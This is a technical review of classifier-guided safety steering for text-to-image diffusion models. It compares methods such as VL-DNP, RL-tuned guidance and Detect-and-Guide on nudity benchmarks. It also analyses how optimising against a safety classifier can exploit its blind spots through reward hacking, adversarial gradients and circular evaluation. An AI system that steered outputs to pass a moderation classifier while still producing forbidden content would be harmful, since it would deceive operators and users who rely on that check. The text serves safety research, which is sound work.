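Chang and colleagues suggest that VL-DNP works because it uses narrow terms such as "Buttocks" and drops each one when it is no longer needed. They did not test this by comparing it with a sampler given the same words from the start. Golan, Nitzan and colleagues made a similar comparison in *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025), but their goal was to generate unfamiliar objects. At each step, they asked a vision-language model what was forming, for example what kind of pet, and added its answer to a growing negative prompt.

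When the negative prompts came from a vision-language model's answers about the forming image, the generated objects scored between 0.16 and 0.40 for novelty, depending on the model. Negative prompts that GPT-4o listed in advance scored about 0.10, and lists taken from a run with different starting noise scored 0.065, the same as an ordinary prompt. Applying a run's own final list from the first step also produced more conventional objects, which suggests that timing matters as well as wording.

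When the sampler used only the latest answer, the score was 0.06, which Golan and colleagues attribute to the image drifting back towards objects the model had already identified. VL-DNP also drops earlier answers, so unsafe content might return in the same way. The comparison is indirect, though, because a picture pushed away from cats can turn into a dog or a rabbit, whereas a picture without nudity has many acceptable forms.

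### A learned strength

In VL-DNP, the vision-language model generates the negative prompt, but the operator still sets the guidance strength. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) instead keeps the unsafe text fixed and uses a small trained network, called a policy, to set how strongly to push generation away from it.

The verdict originally comes from two moderation classifiers, NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service. During training, the system decodes predicted clean images and combines the two classifiers' scores, weighted 0.4 and 0.6. Decoding and scoring images repeatedly in every run would be slow, so the researchers trained a small probe on 5,000 unsteered runs to estimate the combined score directly from the predicted clean latent.

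The direction of the push comes from the generator. Let $\Delta^c$ be the difference between the noise predictions for the user's prompt and the empty prompt, and $\Delta^u$ the corresponding difference for the unsafe text. For each number $j$ in the latent,

$$d_j = \begin{cases}\operatorname{sign}(\Delta^u_j)\,\min\bigl(|\Delta^c_j|,|\Delta^u_j|\bigr) & \text{if the signs agree and } |\Delta^u_j|\ge 0.05\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

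The sampler then changes the guided prediction, $\epsilon_{\text{base}}$, to

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{base}} - \kappa\,a\,d$$

Here $\kappa$ is fixed at 3, and the policy sets $a$ to a value between 0 and 1. In the running pixel example, $\Delta^c$ is 0.3 and $\Delta^u$ is 0.2, so $d$ is 0.2. At full strength, the guided prediction falls from 2.45 to 1.85 and the predicted clean value rises from −0.84 to −0.39.

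The formula also limits the size of the policy's correction. Ordinary guidance at a scale of 7.5 adds 7.5 times $\Delta^c$, and the correction removes at most 3 times $\Delta^c$. It can therefore cancel no more than 40 percent of the prompt's effect on any element of the latent, and it does nothing where the prompt and the unsafe text push an element in opposite directions.

The policy acts at every fifth step of a 50-step run. Its inputs are the step number, the probe's score, and summary statistics of the latent and the noise prediction. It also has a memory of earlier steps. After each action, it receives a reward:

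$$r = \lambda(t)\,(s_{\text{before}}-s_{\text{after}}) - 0.001\,a^2 - 0.05\,\|z-z_{\text{base}}\|^2$$

The first term rewards a fall in the probe's unsafe score $s$, with a weight $\lambda$ that rises from 0.1 to 1 during the run. The other terms penalise strong actions and any change they cause in the latent $z$. Once the image is finished, the policy receives a further reward for the image's visual appeal and match to the prompt, minus the full classifiers' unsafe score.

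These rewards require only scores, so the method can learn from OpenAI's service without its gradients. Giving more weight to late steps makes sense for the probe, because the predicted clean image is more reliable then. This weighting may not suit the sampler, since early pushes worked better in several experiments described earlier.

The test used 647 I2P prompts and adversarial versions of them. Each cell in the table gives the share of unsafe images for the original prompts, then for the adversarial ones.

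| Generator | None | Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | SAFREE | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 41%, 49% | 23%, 20% | 21%, 20% | 21%, 17% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 42%, 47% | 22%, 21% | 20%, 22% | 19%, 20% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 44%, 52% | 24%, 25% | 23%, 23% | 23%, 19% |

The policy roughly halves the share of unsafe images, but its lead over SAFREE is small. The 21 percent for Stable Diffusion 1.5 may be slightly too high, because the paper's breakdown by category averages 19 percent. The policy's advantage is clearer on harmless images, where it raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's FID (lower is better) from 14.43 to 15.76, compared with 17.12 for SAFREE and 18.79 for Safe Latent Diffusion.

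NudeNet and OpenAI's service, which were used to train the policy, also classified these images. Q16, which was not used in training, showed a similar small lead for the policy on Stable Diffusion 1.5, flagging 20 and 18 percent of its images as unsafe compared with 23 and 22 percent of SAFREE's.

Replacing the learned strength with a constant 0.5 raised FID to 17.21 and the average worst unsafe score in a batch of 25 original prompts from 0.68 to 0.76. The researchers tried only one constant, so another fixed value might work better. Removing the step-by-step reward did more damage, increasing the unsafe share from 19 to 31 percent. With only a final reward, the policy received no direct signal about which actions had helped.

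Acting on the classifier's verdict at every step modestly lowered the unsafe share, from 21 to 17 percent, but increased the time from 2.05 to 4.35 seconds. Acting at every sixth step raised the unsafe share to 34 percent, a surprisingly large jump for one fewer action in the run. The researchers attribute it to unsafe content spreading between checks.

The paper also tests whether the detector remains accurate once steering has changed its input, which most work on early detection does not measure. The probe missed 4 percent of the images its teacher classifiers labeled unsafe on unsteered runs and 6 percent on runs under the policy. That is a small loss, although it measures agreement with the teachers and not with people. The paper acknowledges that the probe inherits the teachers' gaps and biases, and that a single strength along one direction may not be enough when a prompt combines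 several kinds of harm. Safe Latent Diffusion's combined list of terms worked badly in that situation.

### Choosing a region or words

Changing only the unsafe part of an image should do less damage than changing all of it. In *Detect-and-Guide*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) locate the unsafe part using the generator's cross-attention maps. At first, the map for "nude person" was too broad, spreading into the background and highlighting a cat. They fixed this by adjusting the vectors for those words using eight annotated images, five of them unsafe.

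During sampling, the method pushes only where the adjusted map responds. The push grows with the strength of the response at each location and with the size of the detected area. On 931 sexual I2P prompts with four images each, the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet found fell from 1,070 to 86, compared with 207 for the strong setting of Safe Latent Diffusion. On MMA-Diffusion, the number fell by 78 percent.

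The Detect-and-Guide paper also reports FID against real photographs, to measure quality, and against the unmodified generator's own images, to measure how much each method changes harmless pictures. Against photographs, Detect-and-Guide scored 58.22 and the unmodified generator 58.03, so quality was about the same. Against the generator's own images, Detect-and-Guide scored 23.67, compared with 41.14 for the strong setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, so it altered harmless pictures less. ESD, the fine-tuning method, scored 50.55 against the generator's images but 58.01 against photographs, which means it changed the pictures a great deal without making them worse by the photograph comparison. This is another reason not to take the fixed negative prompt's high FID in the VL-DNP test as evidence of damage.

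*SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) selects words instead of regions. A small classifier reads the vector for the marker at the end of the prompt, which summarises the whole text. If the classifier calls the prompt unsafe, a search tries removing different combinations of words to find a version with a safety score of at least 0.8 whose vector still has a similarity of at least 0.5 to the original. The classifier's training data included harmless uses of suspicious words, such as bridesmaid dresses in "nude tones".

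Attack success was at most 5.48 percent across the tests, although this figure appears to count unsafe prompts that the classifier let through, not unsafe images. The method removed between 82 and 89 percent of sexually explicit content from images generated with kinds of prompts absent from training. Like SAFREE, it checks only the prompt, not the image as it forms.

*Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also starts with a verdict on the prompt, but uses it to edit the finished picture. If the prompt looks unsafe, the system generates an image without showing it to the user. It then adds noise to one patch of the latent at a time, measures how much this reduces the picture's similarity to the harmful concept, and blurs the patches that contribute most to that similarity.

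This blurring removed between 96.7 and 99.7 percent of the nudity that NudeNet had found in four prompt sets. The high rate is unsurprising because a detector has little to find in a blurred area. The method is closer to automatic censorship than to steering. It leaves the rest of the picture intact, but the user gets a blur where a steered sampler might have drawn clothes.

### The case for the loop, premise by premise

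In a loop that generates its own negative prompts, a classifier detects forbidden content in the forming image, and the sampler subtracts it. This works only if the classifier detects the content in time and something describes it in words that the generator associates with it. Subtracting those words must then remove the content, rather than introduce it, without changing the rest of what the user requested.

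There is good evidence that detection can come early enough for nudity in a run of about 50 steps. VL-DNP begins checking after about five steps, and its low attack success at high scales suggests that the answers usually come in time. However, in a test that deliberately introduced unsafe content partway through a run, the learned policy left 28 percent of images unsafe with 35 steps remaining and 48 percent with 15 remaining. Li and colleagues found with Detect-and-Guide that some prompts trigger memorised images, which settle within the first five steps and are hard to change afterwards. A four-step generator leaves even less time. DALL·E 3 avoids the timing problem by starting a second run after the classifier has judged a finished image.

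Body parts are easy to name, but what the vision-language model labels inappropriate may still differ from what the operator prohibits. One of the terms that VL-DNP generated was "Male breast", which would be wrong to remove from a beach scene if the policy allows bare-chested men. Including a written policy in the instruction might solve this. Choi and colleagues found that, as fixed negative prompts, lists of objects and injuries worked less well against violence than lists of nudity terms did against nudity. VL-DNP's tests covered only nudity, so they don't show whether a vision-language model could name violence or hate any better.

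An accurate description only helps if the generator connects it with the right content. The cat in the map for "nude person" shows that this connection can fail, and the adjusted vectors show that a few labelled examples can repair it. But a moderation classifier may recognise a symbol or gesture that the generator can draw but doesn't reliably associate with any words. Classifier guidance avoids this problem because it doesn't require naming the content.

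A negative prompt is most likely to introduce the content it is meant to remove when it acts briefly at the start of generation and then stops. VL-DNP partly avoids this risk by waiting until the vision-language model detects unwanted content. But it also drops a term once the content disappears, and Golan and colleagues' results suggest that the content could then return. A false detection could also be harmful, because the sampler would subtract something that was never there.

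At a scale of 7.5, attack success on Ring-A-Bell was 49.5 percent with VL-DNP and 20.0 percent with the fixed prompt. The difference could come from content that returned after its term was dropped, from the steps before the first query, or from content that the vision-language model missed, and the results do not show which. Keeping every term until the end of the run would test the first explanation and would probably be the safer default.

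The evidence that these methods preserve the rest of what the user asked for is strongest for images that never trigger a correction. DALL·E 3 left those images unchanged by design, and VL-DNP changed harmless images very little. Much less is known about acceptable images that the classifier wrongly flags, such as a swimmer in an ordinary swimsuit. CLIP scores on everyday captions are a poor measure of these cases because few everyday captions trigger a correction. A better test would use requests that often cause false alarms and ask people whether the corrected image still shows what the user wanted.

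## Images that satisfy the classifier and still break the rule

When a classifier flags an acceptable picture, the user loses part of that picture. Approving a forbidden picture matters more when the classifier also steers, because steering pushes generation toward images the classifier approves. A moderation classifier only approximates the operator's rule, so some of the images it approves break the rule, and stronger steering may produce more of them.

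A blind spot is forbidden content that a classifier scores as acceptable. Exploiting such flaws is a form of reward hacking, which *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as optimising an imperfect score until results get worse by the true objective. That paper is about retraining, which changes the generator's weights and so affects every later picture, whereas steering leaves the weights unchanged and runs a new search for each picture. Most research on this question uses scores for object class, beauty or brightness, and this section notes which of its few results come from safety classifiers.

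### Accurate scores with wrong slopes

A classifier that is right about nearly every image can still steer images the wrong way. Classifier guidance uses the slope of the classifier's score rather than the score itself, and a function can have almost the right value everywhere and still have the wrong slope.

In the earlier pixel example, brightening the pixel raised the log-probability of safety at a rate of 0.5. Suppose the classifier's probability is also multiplied by $1+0.001\sin(1000x)$, where $x$ is the pixel's value. No probability changes by more than 0.1 percent, so a filter would make almost the same decisions. But the slope of the logarithm gains a term close to $\cos(1000x)$, which swings between −1 and 1. The total slope then varies between −0.5 and 1.5, and where it is negative, guidance darkens the pixel instead of brightening it.

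Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026) prove in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* that such classifiers exist for almost any problem in which the label is uncertain. In a test with 50 input values, they raised the frequency $n$ of a ripple from 10 to 1,000 while shrinking its height. When the height was $1/n$, the classifier's divergence from the true probabilities fell from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, but the mean squared error of its slope stayed near 0.34. When the height was $1/\sqrt n$, the divergence fell from about 0.02 to 0.002, but the slope error rose from about 4 to 300.

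A sufficiently smooth classifier avoids this problem. Adding noise to images smooths the true probabilities, which limits how steep and how curved they can be. Sahu and colleagues show that if the classifier stays within the same limits, a divergence of $\varepsilon^2$ keeps the slope error to about $d\,\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of values in the image. Making the divergence 100 times smaller therefore improves the guarantee only tenfold, and they prove that no better rate is possible in general. They also concede that typical deep networks may not meet all their conditions. Because they added the ripple by hand, their work shows that an accurate classifier can have bad gradients, but not how bad the gradients of real classifiers are.

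### Experiments with real classifiers

Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) presented an early remedy in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*. They altered noisy training images slightly to make the classifier mislabel them, then trained it to label them correctly. The resulting classifier's gradients showed recognisable features of the object. On ImageNet, FID improved from 2.97 with an ordinary noise-trained classifier to 2.85, while recall, which measures variety, fell from 0.59 to 0.56. In a survey covering 200 image pairs, 40.4 percent of answers favoured the new classifier and 32.4 percent the old one.

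The gain is modest, and part of the theory behind it doesn't apply to guidance. Kawar and colleagues point out that adding the same function to all of a classifier's outputs changes their gradients without changing its accuracy. But guidance uses the normalised log-probability, in which the added function cancels. The ripple that Sahu and colleagues describe is the better explanation because it changes the probability.

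Classifiers trained only on clean images have much worse gradients. *GradCheck* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024) used simple pictures of four kinds of sports ball. Its classifier correctly labelled 99.2 percent of clean pictures but only 26.65 percent of noisy ones, which is close to chance. When it steered a generator towards one kind of ball, it classified only 15.63 percent of the results as that ball. Applying the classifier to the predicted clean image instead of the noisy one raised this to 39.06 percent. Smoothing the gradients with running averages made their direction much steadier but, used alone, left the figure at 15.63 percent because the direction was still meaningless. Both remedies together gave 85.94 percent. Each setting was tested on only 64 images, and the same classifier both steered and scored them.

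*Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) repeated the work on a larger scale, with a moving average that keeps 99 percent of the previous direction at each step. On the ball pictures, accuracy rose from 29.63 percent without guidance to 91.05 percent. FID against real pictures of the target ball fell from 155.19 to 18.52, so the images also improved by a measure other than the classifier's output.

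Their experiment with photographs of faces is less reassuring. The researchers tried to generate women, and the classifier labeled more than 99 percent of the guided faces as female. Yet they describe the male faces as slightly altered towards features the classifier treats as female. A small change was apparently enough to get that label. The equivalent in moderation would be a picture altered just enough to pass the detector but still objectionable to a person, although this experiment had nothing to do with safety.

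Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) report a clearer case in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*. They used an ordinary image classifier to steer a generator towards an indigo bird. In one failed run, the classifier's loss still fell to a low level, as it did in a successful run. They blame adversarial gradients, which improve the score through changes that have little to do with the object. To fix this, they average the gradient over ten copies of the predicted clean image, altered by, for example, shifting, resizing or recolouring. A bird is still recognisable after these alterations, but a flaw that depends on exact pixel values is unlikely to survive all ten.

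Combining this with a step size that adapts to the gradient raised the CLIP score on ImageNet to 27.7, compared with 25.9 for the best earlier method. Shen and colleagues used one CLIP model to guide generation and a larger one to evaluate the images, so that an image that exploited the first model would be less likely to score well. They add that training-free methods cannot completely remove adversarial gradients.

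### Steering as a search

A more basic objection to the second step of the argument is that the conditioning target only reweights the generator's images rather than selecting the one with the best score. In the beach example, it raised the probability of any image by at most 24 percent. A sampler that matched this target exactly would therefore make blind-spot images at most 24 percent more common, however safe the classifier rated them.

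Practical samplers don't reach it, as Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, explain with a calculation that needs no flawed score at all. They consider targets of the form

$$\tilde p(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}$$

where $r$ is the score and $\lambda$ the strength. Setting $\lambda=1$ and $r=\log(1-q)$ gives conditioning. The correct push depends on the average of $e^{\lambda r}$ over all the clean images that the noisy image could become. Most implementations estimate this average from one or a few of them.

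Suppose the generator produces single numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the score is $-(x-1)^2$, which is highest at 1. With $\lambda=1$, their formulas give the following results:

| | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0 | 1 |
| Correct target | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Guidance from one sample | 1.08 | 0.14 |

The guided sampler overshoots the best possible value and loses most of the variety it should have kept. Scoring the predicted clean image gives the same average push in this example, so the result is also relevant to the common form of classifier guidance. The score is correct here, and the only harm from the overshoot is lost variety. With a flawed score, the same overshoot would push samples further into regions where the score is least reliable.

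Using more samples corrects the error very slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that $k$ samples can move the result by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\log k}$. They recommend weakening the push while the outcome is still uncertain:

$$\lambda_t=\frac{\lambda}{1+2\lambda\,\sigma_{1|t}^2}$$

Here $\sigma_{1|t}^2$ is the variance of the clean image given the noisy one. In the example, the strength starts at a third of its full value and reaches the full value at the end.

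One test on FLUX.1 used a score that rewarded brightness in the top right of the picture and darkness elsewhere. Ordinary guidance removed the welder the prompt had asked for, while damped guidance kept him. The evidence consists mainly of example pictures, and none of the scores concerned safety. Damping might also weaken protection, because it reduces guidance in the early steps, where several safety methods worked best.

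### High scores for the wrong picture

A faint noise pattern that fools the classifier is unlikely to survive denoising, because the generator has learned what plausible pictures look like and each step pulls the sample back towards them. But a search can also find complete, clean-looking pictures that get high scores from the classifier and are not what anyone wanted.

*MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied such a search with the generator's weights frozen. An earlier method, Direct Noise Optimization, repeatedly generates an image, computes the gradient of a score and adjusts the random noise that went into the image. When prompted for a fly and steered by a beauty score, it produced a high-scoring image with no fly. With a darkness score, it turned pictures almost entirely black, and a white cat named in the prompt disappeared.

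Direct Noise Optimization already limits how unusual the noise can become. Zhai and colleagues show that this isn't enough, because tiny changes in the noise can lead to very different pictures. MIRA instead penalises change in the distribution of images:

$$-r(x_0)+\beta\,\sum_t\sigma_t^2\Bigl(\|s(x_t\mid z_0)\|^2-\|s(x_t\mid z)\|^2\Bigr)$$

The method minimises the average of this quantity. Here $r$ is the score being optimised, $s$ is the generator's score function, $z_0$ and $z$ are the original and adjusted noise, $\sigma_t^2$ is the noise variance at each step, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum is a substitute for a true divergence and can be slightly negative, so keeping it near zero proves little. A separate measure of distance from 900 ordinary images is more convincing. It was 0.063 for MIRA and 0.281 for the earlier method.

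In a study with 100 participants, people preferred MIRA's image in 80.3 percent of comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5, although its beauty scores were lower. On SDXL, a larger generator, and with a different score, the figure was 55.75 percent. The damage from over-optimisation therefore varies considerably between generators and scores.

None of this involved a safety classifier, and results with safety classifiers are mixed. In Carvajal Reyes and colleagues' test, steering away from the concepts in Stable Diffusion's filter increased the share of images that Q16 classified as inappropriate, though image damage may have caused Q16 to misclassify some of them. NudeNet, which played no part in the steering, flagged few images as unsafe under Tan and colleagues' vision-language guidance, so for most images the guidance had not merely exploited a flaw specific to the steering model.

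### When more optimisation makes things worse

Does stronger steering find more violations? Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give the most precise answer, for text. They analyse methods such as best-of-$n$, which generates $n$ candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Let $u$ be a candidate's rank by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and $r_t(u)$ its average true quality. The expected true quality of the winner is

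$$f(n)=\int_0^1 r_t(u)\;n\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

As $n$ grows, the factor $n\,u^{n-1}$ puts more and more weight on the highest ranks, so what matters is the quality of candidates there.

To apply this to images, suppose that 5 percent of pictures are blind-spot violations and that any other picture at rank $u$ is acceptable with probability $u$. The table gives the chance that the winner is acceptable, depending on where those violations rank.

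| Candidates | 1 | 4 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations have the top 5 percent of scores | 45% | 62% | 52% | 7% |
| Violations rank between 0.45 and 0.50 | 48% | 79% | 91% | 98% |

The classifier makes the same number of these errors in both rows. Selection backfires only when the violations score better than pictures that are really safe. A detector that gives a hate symbol and a bowl of fruit equally good scores would not remove the symbol, but stronger selection would not favour it.

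Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as optimisation increases. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of methods, but their theorem allows all four patterns. In their experiments, a large scoring model stood in for true quality, and smaller models were trained on its preferences. When a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, some of the smaller models produced the rise and fall. Another model's scores conflicted with the large model's throughout, and it was best not to optimise for them at all.

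They also propose a way to stop near the peak. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a set of outputs with both the easily computed score and a trusted one, then calculates how many candidates to generate or how strongly to favour high scores. In a test where the score was misleading for only the top 5 percent of 60,000 responses, a well-tuned preference for high scores gave about 10 percent more true quality than always taking the highest-scoring response, once there were about 50 candidates. An operator could set a guidance scale similarly, by having people label images made at several strengths.

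The safety results so far seem to lie on the rising part of the curve, at least for nudity. In Na and colleagues' test, more frequent updates kept improving the defense success rate, but NudeNet both steered and judged the images, so a decline that NudeNet missed would be hard to see. Human counts of violations at increasing guidance strengths would settle the question, but none of the safety studies described here reports them.

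### How much freedom the search has

The ways of using a verdict differ in how many things they can adjust to please the classifier.

| Use of the classifier | What it can adjust | Room to exploit a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the best of $n$ images | The choice among $n$ finished pictures | Small |
| Set the strength of a push | One number at each check | Small for a single picture |
| Supply a negative prompt | A few words at each check | Small to moderate |
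| Follow the gradient in the image | Thousands of values at each step | Large |

The ranking is an inference, since no study cited here compares all four uses with the same classifier. Best-of-$n$ can return a kind of violation no more often than it appears among the candidates. If the generator draws that violation once in 10,000 pictures, choosing from 50 candidates returns it at most 50 times in 10,000, or 0.5 percent of the time, even if the classifier gives it a perfect score. Gradient guidance has no such general limit, because it can create pictures that the generator would almost never have produced.

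A vision-language model that writes negative prompts, as in VL-DNP, has even less opportunity to exploit a flaw than the table suggests, because the system doesn't try different words to see which scores best. If the model overlooks something, the sampler merely fails to remove it. The reinforcement-learning policy sets only ten strengths for any one picture, along directions that come from the generator, but it learned to set them by optimising classifier scores over many training runs. A flaw that many pictures share could influence what it learned.

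*MIRA* contains some indirect evidence that selecting from ordinary images does less damage than a gradient search. In tests with the beauty score on animal prompts, GPT-4o preferred MIRA's images to the best of 50 ordinary ones in 62 percent of comparisons, and to those of Direct Noise Optimization in 80 percent. The order of the two rival methods was reversed for brightness and darkness, probably because ordinary sampling rarely produces very bright or very dark pictures to select from, and GPT-4o also took the score into account.

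Removing the gradient doesn't fully protect the classifier either. Zhai and colleagues tested a score with no usable gradient, based on how small a file the image compresses to. Direct Noise Optimization still reduced a picture of a blue pig to a nearly blank image.

Guidance can also have no effect when the classifier gives only a yes-or-no verdict, because the verdict is constant on either side of its threshold and so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that with such a score and two equally likely kinds of image, guidance leaves the chance of getting the right kind at 50 percent, while generating four images and keeping the best raises it to 94 percent.

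They saw a similar contrast on FLUX.1 with a vision-language model that judged whether a neon sign clearly showed a certain word. The score compared the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No", as Tan and colleagues' signal did for nudity. Guidance raised the score without a matching improvement in the sign, whereas choosing among several images improved the result substantially. Tan and colleagues' success suggests that this kind of signal can be useful, and covering a body is probably easier to achieve with gradients than spelling a word.

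### Staying close to the original model

The targets of the form $p\,e^{\lambda r}$ have a second meaning. Each is the distribution that maximises

$$\text{average score}-\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\text{KL}(\text{new distribution}\,\|\,\text{original})$$

where KL, a standard measure of divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same. A small $\lambda$ makes departures from the original generator expensive. If scores run from 0 to 1, the exact target multiplies the probability of any image by at most $e^\lambda$, which is about 2.7 for $\lambda=1$ and 148 for $\lambda=5$. A violation that was rare to begin with therefore stays rare at low strength, even if the classifier is completely wrong about it.

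A sampler has to approximate this limit in practice, as MIRA does with its penalty. Na and colleagues' embedding guidance, which acts only through the prompt, should have a similar effect. *DocVCE* (2025), which presents a system that alters document images to explain a classifier's decisions, reports that direct classifier guidance generally produced adversarial examples. The system therefore keeps the classifier's gradient only in image patches where it roughly aligns with the gradient of the generator's implicit classifier, so a flaw has to mislead both models in the same way to get through.

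Staying close to the original generator helps only against violations that it seldom produces. In the beach example, the classifier missed the nude figures, and they remained about as common as before because the conditioned target stayed very close to the original generator.

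## What a shared classifier's mistakes do to images and measurements

Every classifier misses some harmful images. When an operator uses the same classifier to steer generation and to judge the results, those images are harder to find, because the operator has no separate check on the classifier's mistakes. The sampler also alters acceptable images that the classifier wrongly flags.

### Extra misses

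Suppose a generator makes 1,000 images, 100 of them harmful, and a classifier catches 90 of the harmful ones. If the operator blocks those 90, users receive the other 10. Suppose the operator instead steers the 90 until the same classifier accepts them, which makes 75 harmless but leaves 15 harmful. Users then receive 25 harmful images, and the classifier flags none of them. The classifier's count of harmful images falls from 90 to zero, while the true number falls from 100 to 25.

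These numbers are invented, and none of the safety studies described here measures the real ones. Steering would cause only part of the increase. If the operator instead replaced the 90 images by generating from fresh noise until the classifier accepted the result, and each attempt had an even chance of being harmful, some replacements would still be harmful. Out of 100 attempts, the classifier would accept the 50 harmless images and 5 of the 50 harmful ones, so about 8 of the 90 replacements would be harmful. A filter avoids this only because it blocks images without replacing them.

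Along with the 15 extra harmful images, users get 75 acceptable pictures that a filter would have withheld. That may be a good tradeoff if the harmful images are only mildly suggestive, but it would be a bad one if they are illegal to distribute.

Steering might also repair some of the 10 images the filter missed. An image that scores 0.4 passes a filter with a threshold of 0.5, but the score still has a gradient that the sampler can follow towards a safer picture. In this example, 15 harmful images would remain even if steering repaired all 10, so it would have to work much better on the other 90 to match the filter. If it repaired half of the missed images, it could fail on at most 5 of the other 90, a success rate of about 94 percent.

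The reply also holds only if the system steers every run. DALL·E 3 starts its second run only after the classifier has flagged a finished image, and many gradient methods act only above a threshold. Such systems don't change most of the images that the classifier misses.

### Adding a different detector

Now suppose a different detector checks all 1,000 finished images and blocks 80 percent of the 25 harmful ones, or 20. It misses 5, which is fewer than the original filter let through. If it also blocks 5 percent of the 975 acceptable images, or about 49, most of the images it blocks are false alarms.

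The 80 percent has to apply to these particular 25 images, which are not a typical sample of harmful content because the steering classifier has accepted every one of them. If A is the steering classifier and B the added detector, the share of harmful images that both miss is

$$P(\text{A misses})\times P(\text{B misses}\mid\text{A misses})$$

If B's errors are unrelated to A's, the last factor equals B's ordinary miss rate, 0.2, and 5 images remain. If B learned from similar data and misses 80 percent of what A misses, 20 remain, even if B catches 80 percent of harmful images on a public benchmark. An exact copy of A would catch none of the images A misses. A mediocre detector whose errors differ from A's can therefore be more useful than an excellent one that shares them.

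Real detectors differ. In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several of them with human labels on AI-made images. Three experts voted on whether each image showed nudity, violence or horror. The detectors' results varied most clearly for horror.

| Detector | How it decides | Horror images caught | Accuracy |
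|---|---|---|---|
| MHSC | A small classifier reads CLIP's image features | 16% | 74% |
| CLIP | The image is matched to the closest of four descriptions | 48% | 75% |
| VQA | A vision-language model answers a yes-or-no question | 95% | 89% |

MHSC missed 84 percent of the horror images, but its accuracy still looks respectable. The paper's scores imply that about 29 percent of the test images showed horror, so a detector that never flagged anything would have been right about 71 percent of the time.

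MHSC missed 84 percent of the horror images, and CLIP, which uses the same kind of image features, missed 52 percent. The two must have missed at least 36 percent of the images in common, because 84 and 52 add up to 136. If MHSC missed everything that CLIP missed, adding it to CLIP as a second check would catch no more horror images. The vision-language model missed only 5 percent, but about a quarter of its horror flags were wrong.

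In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) ran NudeNet, Stable Diffusion's built-in filter and Q16 on the same sets of images. On one set, NudeNet flagged 51 percent of the images, Stable Diffusion's filter 1.5 percent and Q16 12 percent, so nearly half of the images must have been flagged by NudeNet but passed by Stable Diffusion's filter. On the largest set, with more than 138,000 images, NudeNet flagged 31 percent, Stable Diffusion's filter 36 percent and Q16 12 percent.

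This disagreement doesn't prove that the detectors would catch each other's misses, because many of the extra flags may be false alarms. Stable Diffusion's filter is meant to detect sexual concepts, yet it flagged 41 percent of images from prompts about social bias and 40 percent of images from sexual prompts. To choose a second detector, an operator would need to have people label a sample of the images that the steering classifier accepts, then measure how many of the harmful ones the new detector flags.

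### Circular evaluation

A study that steers and scores with the same classifier has the same problem as the operator in the example. The flag rate can fall because the images have become safer or because steering has produced unsafe images that the classifier misses. To tell these apart, researchers can also score the images with a detector that wasn't used for steering. If the sampler is exploiting flaws in the steering classifier, that classifier's flag rate should fall further than the other detector's. Comparing these drops is better than comparing the final rates, because detectors differ in how strict they are.

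Na and colleagues acknowledge that using NudeNet in both roles could bias their nudity results. They also evaluated the images with a separate classifier, Falconsai. Its results differed from NudeNet's in places, but embedding guidance still performed best. They plot Falconsai's rates without stating how much each one differs from NudeNet's, so this check supports the ranking of the methods more than any particular success rate.

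Their violence test separates steering from judging better, since CLIP supplied the gradient and GPT-4o judged the results. As a check on GPT-4o, Na and colleagues also scored the images with Q16 and found a correlation of 0.943 between the two judges' safety rates across methods and settings. Rates can correlate perfectly and still differ, as they would if one judge rated 20, 40 and 60 percent of three sets safe and the other rated 50, 60 and 70 percent safe. Q16 also relies on CLIP's image features, so it could share some of the steering model's errors.

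*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* gives enough figures to compare how far the share of unsafe images falls according to each classifier. The table shows that share without a safeguard and with the learned policy, as scored by the two classifiers used to train the policy and by Q16, which was not used in training.

| Generator and prompts | Training detectors | Q16 |
|---|---|---|
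| Stable Diffusion 1.5, original | 41% → 21% | 43% → 20% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, adversarial | 49% → 17% | 51% → 18% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, original | 42% → 19% | 44% → 18% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, adversarial | 47% → 20% | 49% → 19% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, original | 44% → 23% | 45% → 22% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, adversarial | 52% → 19% | 53% → 18% |

The fall is one to three points larger under Q16 in every row, whereas it would be smaller if the policy were exploiting flaws in its training detectors. The policy's average lead over SAFREE also grows, from 1.7 points under the training detectors to 3.2 under Q16. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* therefore shows no sign that the policy merely learned to satisfy its training detectors. This result may not apply to methods that follow a classifier's gradient, which have more opportunity to exploit a flaw.

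Chang and colleagues steered VL-DNP with Qwen2.5-VL and scored its images with NudeNet, so a flaw found only in Qwen can't explain their low attack success rates. They didn't also score the finished images with Qwen, so we don't know how much doing so would have exaggerated the improvement. NudeNet could miss a picture that is sexual without exposing any body parts.

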